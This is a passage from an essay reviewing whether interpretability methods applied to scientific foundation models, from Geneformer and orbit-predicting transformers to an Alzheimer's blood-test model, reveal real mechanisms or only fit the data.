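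Geneformer's attention weights scored 0.704, about the same as plain correlation between the two genes' activity (0.703). Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881. This ranking ignores which gene the biologists turned down, so it seems that highly variable genes tend to respond to almost any disturbance. Variance and two other simple statistics together scored 0.895, and adding the attention weights changed this by less than 0.001. In a second cell type, attention scored higher than correlation (0.75 against 0.66), but the simple statistics scored higher still, and adding attention again did not improve on them.

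The weights do contain some biology. In one late layer, they matched a database of known regulatory pairs with a score of 0.75. It is less clear how much of this match reflects regulation, because correcting for simple statistics of gene activity removed 76% of the above-chance signal in one of Kendiukhov's analyses and 3% in another.

Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched known regulation had no significant effect (0.701 against 0.704), but switching off 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, but it would be a mistake to rely on this result.

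The baseline score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13, and information flows only forwards through the network. If the runs with heads disabled were also scored at layer 13, disabling heads in later layers could not have changed the score, and the heads that match known regulation are concentrated in late layers. This would explain why disabling all of layer 14 left the score exactly at its baseline. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study tests parts of the models rather than their full predictive capacity, and that it has no positive control, meaning a known regulatory structure that the method is shown to detect.

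Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whole models. They took five single-cell foundation models and two other deep-learning models, and asked what happens when biologists raise the activity of two genes at once. The models could learn from 100 single-gene experiments and 62 pairs, and then had to predict 62 new pairs. The baseline just added the two separate effects:

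$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the gene activities after each single change and $y_0$ is the activity in untreated cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. They were also no better at predicting which genes would depart from the sum than a baseline that assumes nothing ever changes. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other models did not vary with the genes that the biologists had altered.

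*Systema* reports that simple averages performed comparably to scGPT and two other methods across ten datasets. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But if a model cannot predict the effect of changing a gene's activity, a faithful explanation of it is unlikely to reveal what the gene does.

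One result suggests that the models lacked data from experiments that change genes. The only method that consistently beat all the others was a linear model pretrained on a separate set of such experiments. Pretraining on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly.

### Many models that fit equally well

Even a model that predicts its data perfectly can mislead, because other models may predict the same data equally well in different ways. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

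Suppose gene A drives gene T, so that $T = 2A$. Gene B has no effect on T, but the same regulator switches on both A and B, so $B = A$ in every measured cell. A model of the form $T = aA + bB$ then fits perfectly whenever $a + b = 2$.

| Model | What a faithful explanation reports | Predicted change in T if B alone falls by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2A$ | Only A matters | 0 |
| $2B$ | Only B matters | −2 |
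| $A + B$ | A and B matter equally | −1 |
| $5A - 3B$ | A raises T and B lowers it | +3 |

All four explanations are faithful, but three of them are wrong about the cell. More measurements of the same kind would not help, but an experiment that lowered B alone would single out the first model.

Real correlations are rarely perfect, but measurement error can still make the wrong variable look like the better predictor. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and T is $2A$ plus random noise with a variance of 1. The model $2A$ then explains 80.0% of the variation in T, and $2B$ explains 78.4%. With enough cells, a researcher could tell the two apart. But if the instruments measured B exactly and A with an error variance just over 2% of A's own variance, B would predict T better.

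One reply is to train several models and trust the explanations they agree on. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, write that explanations are more likely to reflect the causes of a disease if they are consistent across independent models. Agreement rules out some accidents of training. If random starting weights led one model to rely on A and another on B, the disagreement would be a useful warning.

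But models can also agree because they share a bias. Imagine that a thousand teams fit the gene data, and each team adds the common penalty $a^2 + b^2$ to discourage large coefficients. Among the solutions with $a + b = 2$, the penalty is smallest at $a = b = 1$, so all thousand teams report that A and B matter equally, and all of them are wrong. How much their agreement should count depends on the ratio

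$$\frac{P(\text{models agree} \mid \text{the feature is a real cause})}{P(\text{models agree} \mid \text{the feature is not a cause})}.$$

When every model learns from the same data in a similar way, this ratio can be close to 1, in which case their agreement provides almost no evidence.

In a similar case, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues were surprised to find the same pair of haemoglobin genes repeatedly among the strongest predicted interactions, across models and experiments. This looks like a shared error rather than a discovery, because most of the models predicted almost no change where the single-gene experiments had shown strong effects.

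Agreement is stronger evidence when the models learned from different data. Networks trained at hospitals with different equipment would probably not all rely on the same X-ray markers. But some confounders appear everywhere. Oh and Jin give the example of patient positioning, which was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the COVID-19 study's datasets. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal whether a network relied on the disease or the positioning, but the data might never include one. Researchers would have to create the case themselves, for instance by imaging every patient in the same position.

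### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that if many models fit about equally well, one of them may be simple enough for people to read, and developers should look for that one instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. She also argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) disagrees with her conclusion but reports that she has some support from complexity research, which found that producing explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

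Her case is strong for high-stakes decisions, where a readable model removes any doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but the model may still describe the world inaccurately. For example, the model $2B$ is as readable as a model can be, yet a biologist who believed it would waste months studying gene B.

Rowan and Doostan (2025) make a related complaint about symbolic regression in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers often call a formula interpretable because it is short, when scientists need to understand the mechanism behind it. Since people usually understand a mechanism by connecting it to things they already know, they doubt that a discovery can be both novel and interpretable. The natural slope of a knot seems to be a counterexample, though it comes from mathematics and the mathematicians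 supplied its meaning themselves.

Posner and colleagues propose building in a preference for simple, reusable mechanisms instead of limiting developers to small models. This would be unnecessary if models became readable on their own as they improved. Colin and colleagues tested six vision models with 377 participants and found no significant correlation between a model's performance and how well people understood its features. This is a weak test, because with only six models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. But seven of the nine correlations were negative, which doesn't support the idea that models become more readable as they become more capable. People best understood features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image, and developers can train models to have such features.

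### Whether a perfect model would be enough

Some philosophers doubt that better prediction alone would provide an explanation. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, imagines a scientist who trains an ordinary network to forecast the weather, correctly predicts a thunderstorm, and wants to know why it happened. The network supplies an argument of sorts: the earlier conditions were $x$, the atmosphere behaves as the network's function $f$ describes, and so a storm follows.

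For this to explain the storm, the premise about $f$ would have to contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation meets this condition because its programmers built it on the equations of fluid motion. The network might meet it too, but the scientist typically can't tell, and nobody can justifiably accept or reason with an explanation they have never seen. When researchers know that a network contains an explanation, it may be because they put much of it there. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", as when a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart allows that success across an extremely broad range of cases might show that a network had found real laws or causes, but considers present-day networks too narrow for that inference.

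Oh and Jin argue that the gap would remain even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation. Scientists test a model by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and they test an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test checks how the phenomenon produces those outcomes. Two models with different internal workings could therefore both predict perfectly and be explained perfectly, even if only one worked as the phenomenon does. A scientist who had the right one would hold a true belief about the phenomenon only by luck.

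Designers could build the right causal structure into the model, but Oh and Jin argue that this structure would then be assumed rather than discovered. The same objection applies to mechanistic world models, although a preference for simple mechanisms is a much weaker assumption than Newton's laws.

Oh and Jin's argument is convincing about internal workings but less so about cause and effect, which they also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. Suppose a model of gene T were right about every possible cell, including cells in which somebody had lowered B alone. It could not be $2B$, $A + B$ or $5A - 3B$, because each of those gives a wrong answer for such a cell. Its computations might still look nothing like the cell's chemistry, but a faithful account of how its output depends on A and B would get the effects right. The experiments on B are outside evidence, as Oh and Jin would say,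 but the example shows why a model's record on interventions is much better evidence about causes than its record on passively collected data.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

People who use explanation methods can accept nearly all of this and keep using them, because an explanation used to suggest a hypothesis worth testing need not establish anything about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* takes roughly this position, arguing that approximate explanations can provide justified insight when researchers define their limits and test them empirically. Beisbart also accepts that networks can help scientists infer explanatory information and discusses a machine-learning model of global temperature that reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influence.

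Oh and Jin agree that an explanation can support a claim about how a phenomenon *might* work. They add that even a candidate hypothesis needs support from outside the model, such as a fit with existing theory or a feasible test, because a faithful explanation does not distinguish real features from quirks of the training data. For the knot theorem, a proof provided that support.

I think the reply succeeds, but it also implies that the explanation should yield better hypotheses than a method requiring less effort would.

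In Kendiukhov's main experiment, Geneformer's attention weights ranked genes no better than a correlation that anyone can compute without training a model on 30 million cells. How much this matters depends on the cost of testing. Mathematicians could check a bad conjecture against large datasets of knots at little expense, but a biologist with a thousand candidate gene pairs may be able to afford laboratory tests on only ten, so finding a real interaction depends almost entirely on how good the ranking is.

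## Whether accurate prediction means the model learned the mechanism

Biologists often can't check an explanation of a cell model, because they are still working out how the cell works. Planetary motion is an easier test case, since physicists know the mechanism and can simulate as much data as they like. Its history shows the difference between predicting and explaining. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects.

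### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets and listed the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. The lists contained 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

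On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted no planet would move.

Vafa and colleagues looked at how the model learns rather than probing its activations for forces, because a probe might find forces even if the model did not use them. Any learner has to go beyond the examples it has seen, and its inductive bias determines how. A physicist who knows Newton's laws will extend a few measurements in ways that fit those laws. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should do the same.

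### The inductive bias probe

The probe needs a candidate account of the world, made up of a set of states and a rule $\phi$ that gives the state $\phi(x)$ behind each input $x$. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The researchers create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. They train a fresh copy of the model further on each dataset (fine-tuning) and record that copy's predictions for other inputs.

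Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. When outputs are 0 or 1, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

where the probabilities run over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the model respects state, by treating inputs with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by treating inputs with different states differently.

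An example with four lists of Othello moves shows how this works. Lists $x_1$ and $x_2$ lead to board A, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ lead to board B. Lists $x_1$ and $x_3$ end with the same move, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ both end with another. Each dataset gives each board a label of 0 or 1, which applies to both lists that lead to it, so there are four possible datasets. The learner is given only the labels of $x_1$ and $x_4$ and must predict the other two. The table shows what three learners would predict for $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ in each dataset.

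| Learner | A=0, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=1, B=1 | R-IB | D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes by the board | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last move | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the label of $x_1$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs of inputs have the same board, which gives eight comparisons over the four datasets. The learner that relies on the last move makes the same prediction for both inputs in four of them. Four pairs have different boards, which gives 16 comparisons, and the learner's predictions agree in 12.

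The learner that bases its predictions on the board has a D-IB of only 0.5 because the two boards happen to get the same label in half the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. The two measures have to be read together because the third learner has a perfect R-IB even though it ignores its input, and a learner that guessed at random would match the first learner's D-IB on average.

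An orbit's state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which all vary continuously, so the possible states cannot be listed. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the outputs were simple functions of the state. They compared it with an "oracle", a learner that is given the true state. When the oracle's outputs for two orbits are close, the transformer's should be too. But the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

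### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly for Newton's law of gravitation. Under this law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of this force, then ran symbolic regression on each of five samples of its predictions.

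| Sample | Formula for the force |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $\frac{1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))}{m_2 + 1/r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The search procedure was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers ran it on an oracle that predicted each force from the two known cases with the most similar true states.

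Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that its force predictions follow no simple law. All five formulas describe one fine-tuned model, and the samples were random draws from one test set, so nothing in an input would indicate which law to apply. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when its input is mostly noise. For example, if $m_1$ in the second formula is the planet's mass in solar masses, which the simulation kept below 0.001, then $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ is always about 0.54, and the formula is effectively a constant.

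Even the weaker conclusion counts against the idea that a model that predicts accurately must have learned the mechanism. The researchers also tried an easier setting with only two bodies of similar mass. This time the formula was $m_1/e^r$, which at least makes the force weaken with distance but is still not Newton's law.

### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in Othello, and between 99.2% and 99.9% of the networks' top choices were legal. After fine-tuning for the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. For the other four networks, training on Othello games raised the first score and lowered the second.

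The researchers suspected that the networks had grouped boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart does not help a network that only has to predict a legal move. Consistent with this, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks' boards were often wrong but still allowed the same moves as the real ones, so they had often kept just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

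Li and colleagues, by contrast, had read the colour of nearly every square from an Othello network's activations. The two results are compatible, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. A network that scores low on the inductive bias probe may also still have learned something useful. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that had not learned Othello first.

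Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the view that language models learn the board. They trained seven models on Othello and looked for a linear map that would line up one model's activations with another's. The activations matched with up to 99% accuracy, and Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models had all induced the board's layout. But the activations might also match closely if the models had all learned only which moves are legal. With the most training data, the models chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row, a surprisingly large increase for models that track the board accurately.

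Othello also shows how much a probe's results depend on the labels the researcher chooses. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly at classifying squares as black, white or empty. As Yuan and Søgaard recount, later researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" relative to the player to move, and the error rate fell below 10%. The model had encoded the board linearly all along, but by player rather than by colour. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two boards are the same, not on how the squares are labelled. A researcher still has to propose boards as the states, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

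### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed for reasons that are easy to fix. The first reason they give is how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so at first the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than the lists for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

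It had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the published model and used a linear probe to read each bin's position from its token's numbers. The $R^2$ was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance. This may not be the whole explanation, because the model predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored nonlinearly, but they show that a good linear map is possible with fewer bins or more data. In a simpler one-dimensional experiment, the error of the map followed

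$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A simpler solution is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the model's predictions become its next inputs, until the planet falls into the star or flies off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model had to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, models that used ordinary numbers beat models that used bins at every dataset size tested.

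These changes did not produce Newton's theory. A model that could see the last 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler would have done. The researchers then restricted the model to the last two positions. Newton's law needs no more than that, because for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}(\Delta t)^2.$$

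Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star at step $t$, and $GM$ sets the strength of the star's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path towards the star. Two positions are much less useful for fitting an ellipse, especially if they are noisy.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the quantities each theory needs. For Newton, these were the size and components of the force. For Kepler, they were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector giving its orientation and elongation.

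| Positions the model could see | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So two models can learn from the same orbits, predict them well and represent them in terms of different theories. The models with longer windows made smaller errors, so a researcher who chose the window by predictive performance would have ended up with Kepler's theory rather than Newton's deeper one. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. This is far less than building in the law itself, but nobody has that sort of hint for an undiscovered law.

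The probe scores are also less decisive than the labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" suggest, since even the theory that fits a model less well scores about 0.9. In these simulations every star has the same pull, so a planet's position determines the force on it, and two successive positions nearly determine its whole orbit. Either model therefore has enough information to work out both sets of quantities, and the probes measure only how directly it represents each set. It seems likely that the short-window model computes forces as a step in making its predictions, but nobody has altered its internal representation of those forces to see whether the predicted path changes.

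Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could tell the two models apart only because they already knew about ellipses and forces. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a model trained on simulated orbits learned components whose frequencies fell with the size of the orbit, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991. Here too, the researchers could recognise the close match to Kepler's third law, which gives −1.5, only because they already knew the law.

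### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and could destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the transformer without changing its weights. On 50 test sets that differed from the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After they fine-tuned the whole transformer to predict the force, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so a good part of the first probe's accuracy came from the transformer's processing of those coordinates. The fine-tuned model's deeper layers had changed a great deal and carried less information about the planet's speed and distance.

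Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have learned more from its original training than it did. In the same study, several networks failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova, and probes on the unchanged networks could barely recover the energy of the gas (no correlation exceeded 0.2). After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. The networks had presumably learned about the energy from the fine-tuning data.

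The evidence that the orbit model contained Newton's law is weaker. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, and their best formula had a term in $1/r^2$ and a leftover sine term. A simpler candidate was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, which would make gravity grow stronger with distance. They also suggest that the model lost its physics because the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass. That seems to fit the part of the original experiment that used our solar system, but in the part that produced the five formulas, the stars had between half and five times the sun's mass.

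The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to have learned something. Vafa and colleagues measured what a model does when it learns a new task, while Internò and colleagues measured what a probe can read from it beforehand. Both could be right if the model carries information about forces that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. The first measurement matters more to an engineer who plans to adapt the model, and the second to a scientist who wants to extract a law, although the researchers needed the true forces to train the probe.

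### What would show that a model uses a method

The orbit studies leave open whether a model computes with a quantity found inside it. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) set out four criteria for showing that it does, and tested them on 25 small transformers. They trained the transformers to predict the next position $x$ and velocity $v$ of a weight bouncing on a spring from its earlier positions and velocities.

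They considered three textbook methods that a transformer might use. If friction is absent, the motion obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ v \end{bmatrix} = A \begin{bmatrix} x \\ v \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega^2 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\omega$ depends on the stiffness of the spring and the size of the weight. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current position and velocity by $e^{A\Delta t}$, which gives the exact answer. The Taylor method approximates this matrix by the first few terms of $I + A\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}(A\Delta t)^2 + \dots$, and the multistep method combines several earlier positions and velocities. Each method has an intermediate quantity that a model would need in order to use it.

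The first criterion is that a probe can read the intermediate quantity from the model. The second is that models make better predictions when the quantity is easier to read from them. Kantamneni and colleagues count both as correlational evidence. The third, which they call weak causal evidence, is that the quantity accounts for most of the variation in some set of activations, since this is unlikely if the model doesn't use the quantity. The fourth, strong causal evidence, is that the model's output should change with the quantity when researchers replace the activations with ones calculated from the quantity alone.

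| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Readable by a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Linked to better predictions | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Accounts for the activations | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Share of models that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential scores best on every criterion, and replacement worked better than guessing in 18 of the 25 models. The other two methods do fairly well on the first two criteria, so anyone who had tested only one of them would have been misled. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and found that the other two methods got probe scores close to those in the real models. Evidence that a model uses one method can therefore appear because it uses a different method with related intermediate quantities.

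The study gives good evidence that many of the transformers use the matrix $e^{A\Delta t}$, which turns each position and velocity into the next. But a transformer could estimate the entries of this matrix from earlier steps without computing an exponential or representing the stiffness of the spring. Saying that it "uses the matrix exponential method" therefore suggests that it learned more physics than the study shows.

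The results were also much weaker when the researchers added friction. No method's intermediate quantity then accounted for more than 16% of the variation in activations, and the researchers reported no successful replacements. If the criteria give a clear answer for a frictionless spring but an unclear one for a spring with friction, they will probably be hard to apply to a weather model.

### Tests that need less of the answer

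One way to rely less on a known law is to check a model against itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. Each agent has an internal model that predicts the effects of its actions. The researchers ran this model forward several steps and compared the internal state it predicted with the one the agent formed after receiving the actual observations. The two should match if the model follows the environment.

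Agents' internal predictions often didn't match what actually happened, even when the agents did their task well. In one agent trained on 30 tasks, success at a task had no significant correlation with the quality of the internal predictions (−0.11). The researchers removed the parts of another agent that had learned directly from reward, leaving it to plan with its internal model alone. Its performance on the pendulum and cart tasks fell sharply when it worked from images. The removed parts had been making up for a poor internal model, so success at a task is even weaker evidence than accurate prediction that an agent has learned the mechanism.

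The comparison needs no equations of motion, but a model that discards most of the detail in its observations can be very consistent with itself because it has little left to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also used probes to check whether each agent's internal state contained the machine's true position and velocity, which they could do because they had the simulator.

Sparse autoencoders could also reduce the need for prior knowledge. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried one on Walrus, a foundation model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation, including stars, plasmas and sound. They chose one of the simplest cases, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and break up into whirls. The autoencoder turned the activations of one of Walrus's layers into 22,528 features.

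That is too many to inspect by eye, so physics had to come back in to narrow them down. The researchers ranked the features by how closely their total activity followed the enstrophy,

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\, dx,$$

where $\omega$ is here the local rate of rotation of the fluid, so that $\mathcal{E}$ measures the total amount of swirling. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over the course of a simulation. But about 10% of all the features passed the threshold for significance, which was 0.30, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the features that matter. The threshold was probably too low as well. They set it by shuffling the time steps, which removes any gradual trend, and two quantities that both drift during a simulation will tend to correlate whether or not they have anything to do with each other.

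Some results were more encouraging. Early in the simulations, the ten top features were active in similar regions of two flows, although one fluid had only a fifth of the other's viscosity. The resemblance faded as the flows developed, and a third simulation showed hardly any clear patterns. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether Walrus lacks a stable representation of the physics or whether their method missed it, since they examined only one layer with one autoencoder. Running the same analysis on a model whose internal method is already known would help. If the autoencoder failed there too, we could infer little from the unclear result about what Walrus had learned.

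## Whether findings drawn from a model hold up in new data

For orbits and springs, researchers could compare what they found inside a model with known laws. Medicine usually has no such laws, so the main test of a finding is whether it holds for new patients.

A doctor who wants to rely on a feature from inside a model first needs evidence that the model uses it. The feature should also predict the disease when researchers measure it without the model, including in patients from other places, and the association should hold after adjustment for confounders. Finally, if the finding is to guide treatment, an intervention should change the outcome. Two studies from 2026 provided some of this evidence, one with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease and the other with abdominal scans.

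### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces enter the blood. The DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and the enzymes cut most easily between them. Many fragments are therefore about 167 base pairs (letters of DNA) long, with 147 wrapped around a spool and the rest leading to the next one. The fragments also carry small chemical tags called methyl groups. Their pattern differs between cell types, so it gives some indication of which tissues the DNA came from.

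The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a foundation model with 7 billion weights, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA sequences and their methyl groups. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The classifier combines the activations for single fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one for each person.

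Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examines how this classifier works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for diagnosis, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

The researchers expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Probes on Pleiades's last layer could accurately read both a fragment's methylation and its length, but this showed only that the layer contained that information. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

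Gradients only estimate the effect of removing a feature, but in the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, such estimates nearly always got the direction of the effect right. The gradients are therefore fairly good evidence that the classifier relied on fragment length or something closely tied to it. Activations for fragments of different lengths also lay along a U-shaped curve, and the researchers studying Pleiades took the curve's shape near 147 and 167 base pairs as a sign that the model represents those lengths especially precisely. This evidence is harder to assess because the study describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

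### Eleven features and 25 people

To test whether fragment length was useful without Pleiades, the researchers computed seven measures of it, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the features that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. They used the eleven remaining features in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

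With 2,478 candidate features and only 81 people, some features will separate patients from controls by luck. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, about 25 would pass a test that lets through one useless feature in a hundred. Resampling does little to prevent this, because a feature that happens to separate the 81 people will also separate most resamples of them. The features therefore have to be tested on other people. Goodfire used 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed from the first group mainly in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how laboratories had processed their blood.

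The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.78 on these 25 people, so it ranked the patient above the control in about 78% of patient-control pairs. If 12 of the 25 were patients, there would be $12 \times 13 = 156$ such pairs. A single patient falling from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 of them and lower the AUROC by 0.08. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from 0.56, little better than chance, to 0.95, which would be an excellent test.

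Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on two kinds of feature from earlier research: methylation patterns and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Features | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length scored 0.23 higher than methylation, but their intervals overlap a great deal. The interval widths suggest the gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the two errors are independent, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The comparison may be somewhat stronger because both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 is far too small to mean anything in a group of this size.

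The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). They suggest the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier would also fail on Parkinson's if it had learned something about how clinics collected the Alzheimer's samples.

### What else changes a fragment's length

Goodfire acknowledges this problem, noting that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with confounders. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the type of collection tube, the delay before processing, and freezing and thawing can all affect the DNA in a sample. If blood waits too long in a common type of tube, white blood cells release their own DNA into it. The share of short fragments also rises within half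 an hour of eating. If patients tended to give blood at a memory clinic after breakfast and controls at a research centre before it, a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by whether they had just eaten.

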